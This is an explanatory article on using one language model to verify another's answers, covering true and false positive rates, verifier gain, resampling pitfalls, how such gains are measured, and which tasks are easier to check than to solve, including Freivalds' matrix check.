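# Can large language models reliably verify other models' solutions, and when does verification improve outcomes?

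## What it means for one model to verify another's answer

LLM verification means asking a large language model (LLM) whether a model's answer to a question, such as a number, a proof or a program, is correct, without showing it the right answer. The model that produced the answer is the solver (some papers write "generator"), and the model that judges it is the verifier. They may be two different models or one model in two roles. People add a verifier because solvers make mistakes and nobody has an answer key for a new question. They hope that judging an answer takes less skill than finding it. How true this is varies a good deal with the task and the pair of models.

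### From problem to verdict

Suppose a solver has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 3, but not by both. Fifty of the numbers are divisible by 2, thirty-three by 3 and sixteen by both, so it adds 50 and 33, subtracts 16 and gives 67. The arithmetic is right, but the answer is wrong because subtracting 16 once still counts each multiple of 6 once. The question excludes those multiples, so the solver should have subtracted 16 twice, which gives 51.

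The verifier now receives the problem and the solver's response. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that casts the verifier as a teacher evaluating a student's answer. The verifier must first write an analysis and then put a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", in a box. A good verifier would point out that the count of 67 still includes 6, 12, 18 and so on, and would end with "incorrect". A worse one would confirm, just as fluently, that 50 + 33 − 16 is 67 and end with "correct".

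Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 14 open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both solvers and verifiers. Their case studies suggest that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they are given. This is sensible when the verifier can solve the problem, but when it cannot, its own wrong result can lead it to reject a correct answer.

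After the verifier has given its verdicts, evaluators compare them with an answer key to measure how accurate the verifier is. The key is not used before then.

### Four outcomes and three rates

An answer is either correct or wrong, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a solver answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and the verifier accepts 54 of the correct answers and 16 of the wrong ones.

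| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 54 (true positives) | 6 (false negatives) |
| Answer is wrong | 16 (false positives) | 24 (true negatives) |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, here 16 of 40, or 40%. Zhou and colleagues instead report the true negative rate, which is one minus the FPR. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 54 of 70, or about 77%.

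Precision matters most to a user who sees only the accepted answers, and it is not a property of the verifier alone:

precision = (solver accuracy × TPR) / (solver accuracy × TPR + (1 − solver accuracy) × FPR)

If both rates stay the same but the questions are harder, so that the solver gets only 20 of 100 right, the verifier accepts 18 correct answers and 32 wrong ones, and precision falls to 36%. In practice, the two rates also shift when the solver or the questions change. Lu and colleagues call the difference between precision and solver accuracy "verifier gain", which was 17 points in the first case.

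Many papers also report verifier accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, computes it from the same four outcomes. In the table, it is 78%. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error and can be high even for a useless verifier. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but filters out nothing.

Some runs end without a verdict because the model reaches its length limit or leaves out the box for its verdict. Lu and colleagues discard these outputs, while Zhou and colleagues count each as half an acceptance, so published rates are not always comparable. A deployed system cannot discard these cases, so the cautious choice is to treat a missing verdict as a rejection.

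### What happens after the verdict

The simplest way to use a verifier is as a filter, where the system shows an answer if the verifier accepts it and otherwise declines to answer. With the figures in the table, the user gets 70 answers, 54 of them right, and 30 blanks, six of them in place of a correct answer. This is selective prediction, which, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), is measured by the error rate on the cases the system answers. A blank does little harm if a person can take over the question, but a lot if nobody can.

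In rejection sampling, the solver keeps drawing answers until the verifier accepts one, rather than leaving the question blank after a rejection. Lu and colleagues stopped after ten attempts and kept the last answer if the verifier had accepted none. More questions get an answer this way, but on a hard question each extra draw is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer.

In best-of-N selection, the solver writes N answers and the verifier picks one. The success rate is limited by coverage, the probability that at least one of the N answers is correct, which can be very high. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a perfect selector choosing among the pooled attempts of the whole leaderboard would succeed on 98.9% of tasks in Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark for AI agents. Real selectors have trouble getting near such a limit. Yes-or-no verdicts cannot rank the accepted answers,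 and LLM judges that give coarse scores often produce ties.

To revise an answer, the solver needs to know what is wrong with it as well as whether it passed. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes a proof and another referees it. The referee returns a summary, a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair, and the loop ends only when both lists are empty. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a pipeline of verification and refinement that solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, far more than the same models solved without it. That improvement comes from the whole loop, including its extra computation, so it does not isolate what the verdicts contributed.

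### Which model checks which

Lu and colleagues sort solver–verifier pairs into three settings. In self-verification, a model checks its own answers. In intra-family verification, the verifier is another model from the solver's family, such as a larger Qwen3 model checking a smaller one. In cross-family verification, the two models come from different families, such as a Llama model checking a Qwen model.

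They also distinguish base models from post-trained ones. A base model has only gone through pretraining, in which it learns to continue text, and it may not follow a question-and-answer format. A post-trained model has been trained further to follow instructions and, in many recent cases, to work through problems at length.

The boundary between model families is partly a convention, so models from different families can still be related. Lu and colleagues treat base and post-trained versions as separate families, so a base Llama 3 checking a post-trained Llama 3 counts as cross-family verification. Their DeepSeek family consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own reasoning model, and pairing one of these with a Qwen model also counts as cross-family.

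Self-verification also comes in two versions. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) distinguishes review in the same session, where the model still has the conversation that produced the work, from review by the same model in a fresh session. Rethlas uses a fresh session for each referee, which sees the proof and its references but none of the reasoning that led to the proof.

### Other things that go by the name of verifier

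Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A pass shows that the program works on those inputs. A proof checker such as Lean gives a stronger guarantee. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program checks every step. This guarantees the formal statement, but people can still disagree over whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. Liu reports such a dispute over OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations.

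According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a verifier's acceptance of an answer must reliably indicate that the answer is correct, checking must take far less work than producing an answer, and a solver trained against the verifier must not be able to learn to fool it. The paper argues that verifiers meeting this standard exist only where formal rules determine whether an answer is correct, as in proof checking, program execution and games.

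A reward model is trained, usually on labeled solutions, to score candidate answers. It often does poorly outside the domains its training data came from. A prompted LLM verifier, the main subject here, is an off-the-shelf model instructed to judge answers. It needs no training data, but it will give a verdict on anything, including questions it isn't competent to judge.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists an "LLM-as-a-judge" among its verifiers, but that judge sees the correct answer and only decides whether the solver's answer matches it. Calling this verification causes confusion because the task is much easier than judging an answer without the key, and a high score at it is no evidence that the same model could do the harder task.

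The difference between LLM review and formal checking matters most when later conclusions depend on earlier ones. *Turing Agent* (2026) draws this distinction for Danus, a mathematical research system that accepts intermediate claims based on a language model's judgment. Later claims in Danus build on accepted ones, so a single false acceptance can undermine much of what follows. Even the strongest models can miss errors. Liu describes a number theory paper in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, a verification agent running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. This is one case, reported by a researcher who works on such agents, but it shows that repeated acceptance by frontier models does not guarantee that a paper is correct.

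### Is checking easier than solving?

For some problems, checking an answer is plainly easier than finding one. Filling in a Sudoku takes many trial placements, but checking a full grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) uses this as a leading example. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the more extreme example of factoring. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP, roughly the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly.

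In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth objected that this intuition is close to circular. NP is defined to contain problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they finish instead of running forever. Writing such a program is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

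Commenters replied that the comparison is lopsided because the writer can choose an easy case while the checker has to handle every case. A checker who cannot tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for a simpler one, or demand a proof that it halts, which is routine to check. Such a checker tolerates a low TPR to keep the FPR near zero. Wentworth answered that the danger lies in cases that look simple but aren't, particularly if somebody is searching for cases that will fool the checker. Another commenter observed that confirming a flaw is usually easy once someone has pointed it out, but confirming that there are no flaws is much harder.

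That last point matters for LLM verifiers because accepting an answer means claiming that it has no flaws. Sending doubtful answers back is a sound policy, but it protects the user only if the verifier flags the answers that are wrong, and no theorem about NP guarantees that it will.

Many ordinary tasks also lack Sudoku's advantage of being easier to check than to solve. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Lu and colleagues make the same point about matrix multiplication and questions of specialist knowledge. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), some false claims can be caught by spotting bad arithmetic or a contradiction with the cited evidence, while others take the same expertise to catch as to answer correctly. It can also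 be hard to define "correct." In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth gives the example of code from an outside contractor, where stating the requirements precisely enough for a formal check can take as much work as writing the code.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some direct evidence that models check better than they solve. Three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and human annotators' labels served as the correct answers. Each model consistently graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right as a solver. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a model that accepted every step would score exactly its solve rate. A higher score means only that the model rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

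### The decisions, in order

Somebody who is thinking of adding a verifier has roughly six questions to settle, and the early ones can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Does a mechanical check exist? If tests, the rules of a puzzle or a proof checker cover the task, they should do the work, and an LLM verifier is for whatever they leave out.
2. Is this task easier to check than to solve, for the models at hand? If the verifier would need to know the answer already, a better solver may be the better purchase.
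3. What should a rejection trigger: a blank, a new sample, a choice among several answers or a revision? The choice determines which error costs more. A false acceptance is worst where nobody looks at the answer again.
4. Which model should verify: the solver itself, a sibling or a model from another family?
5. How much should verification cost? Every call to the verifier is money that could have bought another answer from the solver.
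6. Did it work? Finding out takes a sample of questions with known answers, drawn from the real workload, on which to compare the accuracy of the final answers with and without the verifier.

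## Measuring whether a verifier raises accuracy

Verifier gain, the difference between precision and solver accuracy, depends on three numbers: the solver accuracy p, the TPR and the FPR. Substituting the formula for precision gives

gain = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR) − p

Putting both terms over the same denominator leaves p × TPR − p² × TPR − p × (1 − p) × FPR on top, which simplifies to

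gain = p × (1 − p) × (TPR − FPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

As long as the solver is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the verifier accepts something, the gain has the same sign as TPR − FPR. A verifier therefore helps only if it accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Accepting answers by coin toss gives zero gain. The gain can also be negative in practice. On hard natural-language reasoning problems, Zhou and colleagues found that their verifiers' balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, was below 50%, which happens exactly when the FPR exceeds the TPR.

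If a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 54 correct ones and 12 wrong ones. Precision is 54 out of 66, or 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver's 60%. The verifier also rejects 28 wrong answers, so 82 of its 100 verdicts are right.

Another example pairs a solver that is right 90% of the time with a verifier that has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 70%. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 855 correct ones and 70 wrong ones. Precision is 92.4%, only about 2 points above the solver's accuracy. Yet 88.5% of the verifier's verdicts are right, a higher share than for the verifier with the 22-point gain.

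### Why verifier accuracy misleads

Verifier accuracy is p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR), where p is the solver's accuracy. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the TPR gets 90% of the weight, and even an FPR of 70% lowers verifier accuracy by only 7 points. With that FPR and a TPR of 95%, verifier accuracy is 88.5%, which is below the 90% that a verifier would score by accepting everything.

The problem remains when the solver stays the same. These three verifiers all judge a solver that is right 60% of the time:

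| TPR | FPR | Verifier accuracy | Accepted, out of 100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 82% | 42 | 40 points |
| 90% | 30% | 82% | 66 | 22 points |
| 100% | 45% | 82% | 78 | 17 points |

Gain separates them, but it doesn't measure how many answers the user receives. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, so only the ratio of the two rates affects precision. A verifier with a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 10% has the same 22-point gain as one with 90% and 30%, but it accepts 22 answers out of 100 instead of 66 and rejects 42 correct ones. Anyone who reports a gain should also report the share of answers accepted.

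Gains for different solvers are also hard to compare, because a gain can't exceed the solver's error rate. If TPR/FPR is 3, the gain peaks at 27 points for a solver that is right 37% of the time and shrinks to about 3 points for one that is right 95% of the time. It can help to compare error rates before and after verification instead. In the two worked cases, the error rate among the answers shown falls from 40% to 18% in one and from 10% to 7.6% in the other.

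A verifier's rates also usually change with the solver, so rates measured on one solver are a poor guide to how much the verifier will raise another's accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

### The experiment behind the metric

Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain on 37 open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 21 are post-trained models from Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, and 16 are base models from Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They count base and post-trained versions as separate families, which gives seven in total. Each post-trained model judged the answers of all 21, including its own, for a total of 441 solver–verifier pairs. The base models are there mainly to show what post-training changes.

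The questions come from nine datasets. Six already existed:

- GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics word problems
- AIME, with 963 problems from an American mathematics competition
- CSQA, with 2,442 commonsense questions
- GPQA, with 198 graduate-level science questions
- two parts of the exam collection MMLU, with 316 questions in science and engineering and 308 in the social sciences

Lu and colleagues generated the other three, with 1,000 problems each. One is 3SAT, where the solver finds true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula with at most eight variables. The others are Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells and products of two 4×4 matrices with entries from −5 to 5. These problems are small, so the results do not show how well verifiers perform on large ones.

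The solver was told to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The verifier was told to act as a teacher and judge whether the answer was factually accurate, whether the reasoning was sound and whether the answer fully addressed the question. Both roles used the same sampling settings, with a temperature of 0.7 (some randomness) and a limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments). A program compared the boxed answer with the answer key. Sudoku and 3SAT can have several solutions, so for those it checked the answer against the rules.

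Discarding outputs without a boxed answer, as Lu and colleagues did for both solvers and verifiers, can inflate solver accuracy. Suppose a solver runs out of tokens on 20 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right. Its measured accuracy is 75%, but it answered only 60% of all the questions correctly. Models that reason at length are the most likely to hit the token limit, and they probably do so most often on hard questions. The questions left to score would then be easier than the full set.

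To test whether verifier gain predicts improvement in practice, Lu and colleagues ran rejection sampling with all 144 pairs of the three smallest post-trained models from each of the four families, allowing up to ten attempts. Pairs with a higher verifier gain also improved more, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three.

This is expected if strict verifiers need more attempts. If all questions are equally hard, the solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier has a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 10%, the gain is 22 points when the system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. With a limit of three attempts, the verifier rejects every answer on 47% of questions. The system then returns a rejected answer, so overall accuracy rises by only 8.5 points. With ten attempts, it rises by 19.5 points.

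The test supports using gain to rank pairs of models, and gain takes little compute because it needs only one verdict per answer. But a correlation does not show that the predicted number of points is right, since a metric that predicted double the actual improvement every time would correlate perfectly. Each data point in the comparison is an average over the datasets, which can hide large errors on any one of them. The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, so although the formula also holds for frontier models, the experiment does not show how well it predicts resampling with them.

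### Where pooled gain goes wrong

Lu and colleagues' prediction assumes that the solver has some chance of answering each question correctly. Suppose instead that the solver always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right and the other 50 wrong. The verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, judging each new answer independently. Across all 100 questions, solver accuracy is 50% and the verifier's precision is 75%, so the predicted gain is 25 points.

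For a filter, that figure is correct. The verifier accepts 45 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and the user sees 60 answers, three quarters of them right. Resampling fills in the blanks, and nearly all of the new answers are wrong:

| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | Blank | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 75% |
| 3 | 50 | 33 | 17 | 60% |
| 10 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 51% |
| No limit | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

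If the system keeps trying answers until the verifier accepts one, its final accuracy is 50%, the same as the solver's at the start. Half the questions have no correct answer for the verifier to accept, so a better verifier could only have left more of them unanswered, without raising accuracy.

Filtering and resampling weight questions differently. Filtering weights each question by how often the verifier accepts an answer to it, so questions the solver can't answer count for less. Unlimited resampling gives every question one accepted answer, so all questions count equally. The final accuracy is therefore the average of the per-question precisions, which can be far from the precision of the pooled accepted answers.

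If the solver had been right half the time on every question, resampling would have reached 75%. The same pooled figures are therefore compatible with any final accuracy from 50% to 75%, provided the TPR and FPR are the same on every question. Under that condition, the pooled gain is an upper limit on the actual gain. If the rates differ between questions, the pooled gain can also be too low. Suppose the solver is right half the time on every question, and the verifier is perfect on half the questions and accepts every answer on the rest. Resampling reaches 75%, but pooled precision is 67% because more of the accepted answers come from the questions where the verifier accepts everything.

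Real solvers' success rates vary more between problems than one might expect. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed public samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The model's average solve rate was 27%. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give a coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) of 96%. The measured solve rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

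Pooled precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct across all problems, can overstate how much a verifier raises accuracy. In Iyengar's figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced 100 answers per problem, and one of eight LLM judges, picked at random, gave each verdict. The solver got 11,015 of the 50,000 answers wrong, for an accuracy of 78%. The judges accepted 93.1% of correct answers (TPR) and 50.7% of wrong ones (FPR), which implies a pooled precision of about 87%, almost 9 points above the solver's accuracy. Choosing among accepted answers actually reached about 81%, a gain of about 3 points.

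*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same pattern in code, with unit tests as the verifier and models such as Llama 3.1 and Code Llama as solvers. Problem difficulty was strongly bimodal. The models passed the tests on the easy problems within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. False positives therefore became more common as the number of attempts grew, even though the attempts were independent.

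This matters more when a wrong answer does harm. In the table above, if every wrong answer cancels out a right one, the net score falls from 30 with one attempt to 17 with three and 1 with ten. Stroebl and colleagues scored their coding systems similarly. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with free computation.

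The verifier's error rates, like the solver's, need to be broken down by question. An FPR of 30% may mean that every wrong answer has a 30% chance of passing on each try. It may also mean that wrong answers always pass on 30% of the unsolvable questions and never pass on the rest. In the second case, unlimited resampling on the 50 unsolvable questions from before would produce 15 wrong answers and leave 35 questions unanswered, so 77% of the answers shown would be right, compared with 50% in the first. Iyengar's data fall somewhere between the two cases, since a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

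*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also measures how far off a forecast can be when it ignores this. On GPQA, with 64 candidate answers per question, replacing a single judge call with a majority vote over nine raised accuracy by 4.8 points. A forecast from pooled judge rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points. The judges' TPR and FPR both varied with question difficulty, and pooling removed that link. A forecast that kept each question's own answers and verdicts together predicted a gain of 4.6 points.

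### A gain for each question

Zhou and colleagues avoid most of these problems by computing the result for each question before averaging. They draw 64 answers per question, and the verifier judges every one. The score for a question is the share of correct answers among those accepted. If the verifier rejects all 64, the score is the solver's pass rate, as if the system had picked one of the 64 at random. They define verification gain as the average score minus the average pass rate.

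In the example with 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable questions, each solvable question scores 100% and each unsolvable one scores 0%, so the average is 50% and the gain is zero. This is the right forecast for a system that must answer every question. It would be the wrong figure for a filter, because users benefit when a filter leaves a question blank instead of giving a wrong answer, and this metric doesn't count that benefit.

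Whether a verifier appears to help can depend on how rejected answers are handled. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones out of 100, and accuracy without it is 60%. If the system withholds the 34 rejected answers and they are left out of the count, accuracy is 82%. If the system shows them anyway, accuracy stays at 60%. If it withholds them and each counts as a failure, accuracy falls to 54%, which is worse than having no verifier.

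Iyengar counts unanswered problems as failures, so a verifier can lower accuracy by discarding correct answers. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, an agent with a single attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues. When a verifier discarded patches it considered more likely wrong than right, the rate fell to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

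Zhou and colleagues' metric gives the expected accuracy of a random pick from the answers the verifier accepts, so it does not describe a system that ranks candidates by score. It also takes a lot of compute, since it uses 64 answers and 64 verdicts per question.

To save money, they estimate TPR and true negative rate separately by judging only eight answers per question, four correct and four wrong where possible. A balanced sample is good for measuring the error rates, but not for measuring precision directly. The verifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 70% appears to gain 7.6 points on a half-and-half sample, but the gain is only 2.4 points when the formula uses the solver's real accuracy of 90%.

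### Measuring gain on a labelled sample

A good test uses questions from the real workload, answered by the solver that will be deployed, with the same prompt and settings. Wrong answers from another model and invented errors are poor substitutes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false acceptance rate as varying between problems, and warns that a verifier can be excellent on random errors and still miss the errors its solver tends to make.

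One answer per question is enough to evaluate a filter. If the system resamples, evaluators need several answers to estimate each question's solve rate and acceptance rates. Iyengar's labelled pilots typically used 8 to 64 answers per question.

The next step is to label every answer, including those the verifier will reject. Measuring precision requires labels only for accepted answers, but measuring solver accuracy requires labels for rejected ones too. The labels then need checking, starting with the questions the solver never gets right, because their answer keys may be wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, given 10,000 attempts at each GSM8K problem tested, failed to solve only one, and that problem had a wrong answer key. Automatic grading can also mark a correct answer wrong when its format is unexpected, which is why Zhou and colleagues added an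 LLM grader to their answer-matching program.

Small labelling errors matter a lot when the solver is good. Suppose the solver gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and the grader marks 1% of those as wrong. About one in six of the answers marked wrong is then correct. A verifier with a TPR of 95% and a true FPR of 30% will appear to have an FPR of 40%, because it accepts most of the correct answers that the grader marked wrong.

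An evaluation should run the verifier on every answer with the token limit it will have in use, and count a missing verdict as a rejection. For a filter, it should then compute solver accuracy, TPR, FPR, gain and the share of answers accepted.

An evaluator can measure the effect of resampling by replaying the planned procedure on the saved answers and verdicts. The replay puts each question's answers in random order, takes the first one the verifier accepts within the allowed number of attempts, and counts the right answers, wrong answers and blanks. Stroebl and colleagues did this with 200 saved programs per problem and 1,000 random orders. A replay needs no further model calls, which makes it easy to compare several limits on the number of attempts. It also does not require the questions to be equally hard or the verifier's rates to be constant.

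The number of wrong answers usually limits how precisely the gain can be measured. With 200 questions and one answer each, a solver that is right 90% of the time produces about 20 errors. If the verifier accepts 14 of them, the measured FPR is 70%, plus or minus about 20 points. At a TPR of 95%, the gain could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.5 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes around 320 wrong answers, or 3,200 questions. Drawing more answers per question adds less information than drawing the same number from new questions, because answers to the same question often share a mistake. For the same reason, a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, should resample whole questions rather than single answers.

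If you use the same questions to choose among several verifiers, prompts or limits and to score the winner, its score will be too high, because some of its lead is luck. Iyengar avoided this by choosing settings on half the questions and scoring them on the other half. The comparison should also include the accuracy the same money would buy without a verifier, for instance by generating extra answers and taking a majority vote.

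A measurement of whether a verifier raises accuracy no longer applies when the solver changes. Iyengar used 19 reward models, each with a fixed passing score, to judge wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For 16 of the 19, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often.

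## Which tasks are easier to verify than to solve

Lu and colleagues tested verification on nine datasets. Verifier gain was higher on GSM8K, AIME, 3SAT and Sudoku than on matrix multiplication, CSQA, GPQA and the two MMLU subsets, whether a model checked its own answers, those of another model in its family or those of a model from a different family. Verifier accuracy was also high relative to solver accuracy on the first four datasets.

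| Dataset | Form of the answer | How to check an answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | true-or-false values | put the values into each clause | higher |
| Sudoku | a full grid | look for repeats in rows, columns and boxes | higher |
| GSM8K | a number | redo the arithmetic or put the number back into the problem | higher |
| AIME | a whole number from 0 to 999 | as for GSM8K, though often by solving again | higher |
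| Matrix multiplication | 16 numbers | multiply again | lower |
| CSQA | one of five options | know the answer | lower |
| GPQA | one of four options | know the science | lower |
| MMLU (both subsets) | one of four options | know the subject | lower |

Gain is a better basis for grouping the tasks this way than the ratio of verifier accuracy to solver accuracy, which can be high on hard tasks even when the verifier is useless. For example, if the solver is right 20% of the time, a verifier that rejects every solution is 80% accurate, so the ratio is four.

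Across the datasets, verifier accuracy rose with solver accuracy in self-verification, intra-family verification and cross-family verification. The gain from verification was also larger on datasets that solvers found easier in the intra-family and cross-family settings, but it had essentially no relation to solver accuracy in self-verification. The larger gains on easier datasets are a little surprising, since a gain can't exceed the solver's error rate, which is lower on easy tasks. One explanation is that verifiers are better at telling right answers from wrong ones on easier tasks. But the trend rests on nine datasets that differ in many other ways, so it is only suggestive.

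AIME does not fit the trend. Lu and colleagues suggest that some models may have met similar problems during post-training, which is plausible because the dataset goes back to 1983 and its solutions are public. A verifier that remembers a problem can judge answers to it even if most solvers can't solve it. If so, the gain on AIME is a poor predictor of the gain on new competition problems.

The answer format may also matter. Suppose a verifier solves each problem itself, gets 60% right, and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Its TPR is 60%. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, it accepts a third of the wrong answers on the 40% of problems it gets wrong, so its FPR is 13%. With a thousand possible answers, two models that err independently almost never give the same wrong answer, and the FPR is close to zero. All four knowledge datasets are multiple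 choice in their standard form, while none of the four datasets with higher gains is. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of having few options.

### What a verifier has to do

A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its three parts to be true. The verifier substitutes the proposed values into each clause and rejects the solution if any clause is false. In Sudoku, it rejects the solution if any digit repeats in a row, column or box. Lu and colleagues attribute the gains from verification on these puzzles to the difference in difficulty described by the theory of computation, in which solving takes exponential time and checking takes polynomial time.

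That gap appears only as the puzzles get larger, and these are tiny. In the paper's sample formula, all six clauses contain the variable d, so setting d to true solves it. Even with eight clauses, the most the paper used, a random guess succeeds about a third of the time. At this size, the gains more likely come from using a different procedure to check than to search. The verifier doesn't have to follow the solver's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the solver's mistake.

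Some word problems can also be checked by substituting the answer back in. One problem in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, a 2026 paper discussed below, concerns a boy who has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. If the solver answers 20 trucks, the verifier can calculate that there are 40 cars and 60 vehicles in total, without setting up an equation. An answer of 30 trucks would give 60 cars and 90 vehicles, which is too many. Other problems can't be checked this way. To check how many numbers up to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3 but not both, a verifier has to count again or go through the solver's working line by line.

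Factual questions are the least favorable case for verification. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will reject Canberra and accept Sydney. More careful reasoning doesn't help, because nothing in the question conflicts with the wrong answer. Yuda Song and colleagues found that models could improve their own answers on Sudoku but not on factual recall, and Lu and colleagues later extended this finding to verification by other models.

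### Does a matrix product have a shortcut?

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut for checking matrix products in 1977. Lu and colleagues explain the lower gain on matrix multiplication by saying that checking a product offers "no such shortcut", which is wrong as a general statement.

To test whether AB = C, pick a vector t whose entries are randomly 0 or 1. Multiply B by t, multiply A by the result, and compare with C times t. If C is correct, the two results always agree, so a mismatch proves that C is wrong. Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose the solver makes one slip and gives (4, 6) and (10, 13). There are four possible vectors:

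| t | Bt | A(Bt) | Ct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | error found |

For any wrong product C, at least half of the possible 0-1 vectors t reveal the error. If every coordinate of t is fixed except the one that multiplies a wrong entry of C, switching that coordinate between 0 and 1 changes the mismatch in that entry's row by a nonzero amount. At most one of the two values can therefore make the mismatch zero. Each round with a new random vector misses a wrong product with probability at most one half, so ten rounds all miss it with probability less than one in a thousand.

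*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) reports that each round takes three matrix–vector products. For n × n matrices, that is about 3n² multiplications, against n³ for computing the product the ordinary way. With n = 1,000, twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion and miss fewer than one wrong product in a million. Lu and colleagues used n = 4, where one round takes 48 multiplications and the full product takes 64. Two of the three products need only additions, because t contains only zeros and ones, so a round can be reduced to 16 multiplications. But four of these rounds still take as many multiplications as computing the full product and can miss one wrong product in 16, so the statement is roughly right for Lu and colleagues' matrices.

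If a solver gets only one entry wrong, testing with a fixed vector of ones catches the error and takes less computation. The test compares row sums, and a single wrong entry always changes one of them. It misses errors that cancel within a row, such as a second row of (11, 11) in the example. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* raises this objection to a related checksum method, which misses infinitely many error patterns.

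A prompted model is unlikely to use Freivalds' method on its own, since the verifier prompt suggests no way of checking. The method also needs random vectors, and a model that picks its own may pick predictable ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a protocol that avoids both problems by having an outside program draw the vectors, ask the model for the three products and recompute them exactly. In its example, which has a fixed budget of effort, only five rounds keep both error risks within their limits. Four rounds make accepting a wrong product too likely, and six or more make rejecting a correct one too likely. If the matrices are small, the program could just multiply them itself, since it is already doing exact arithmetic.

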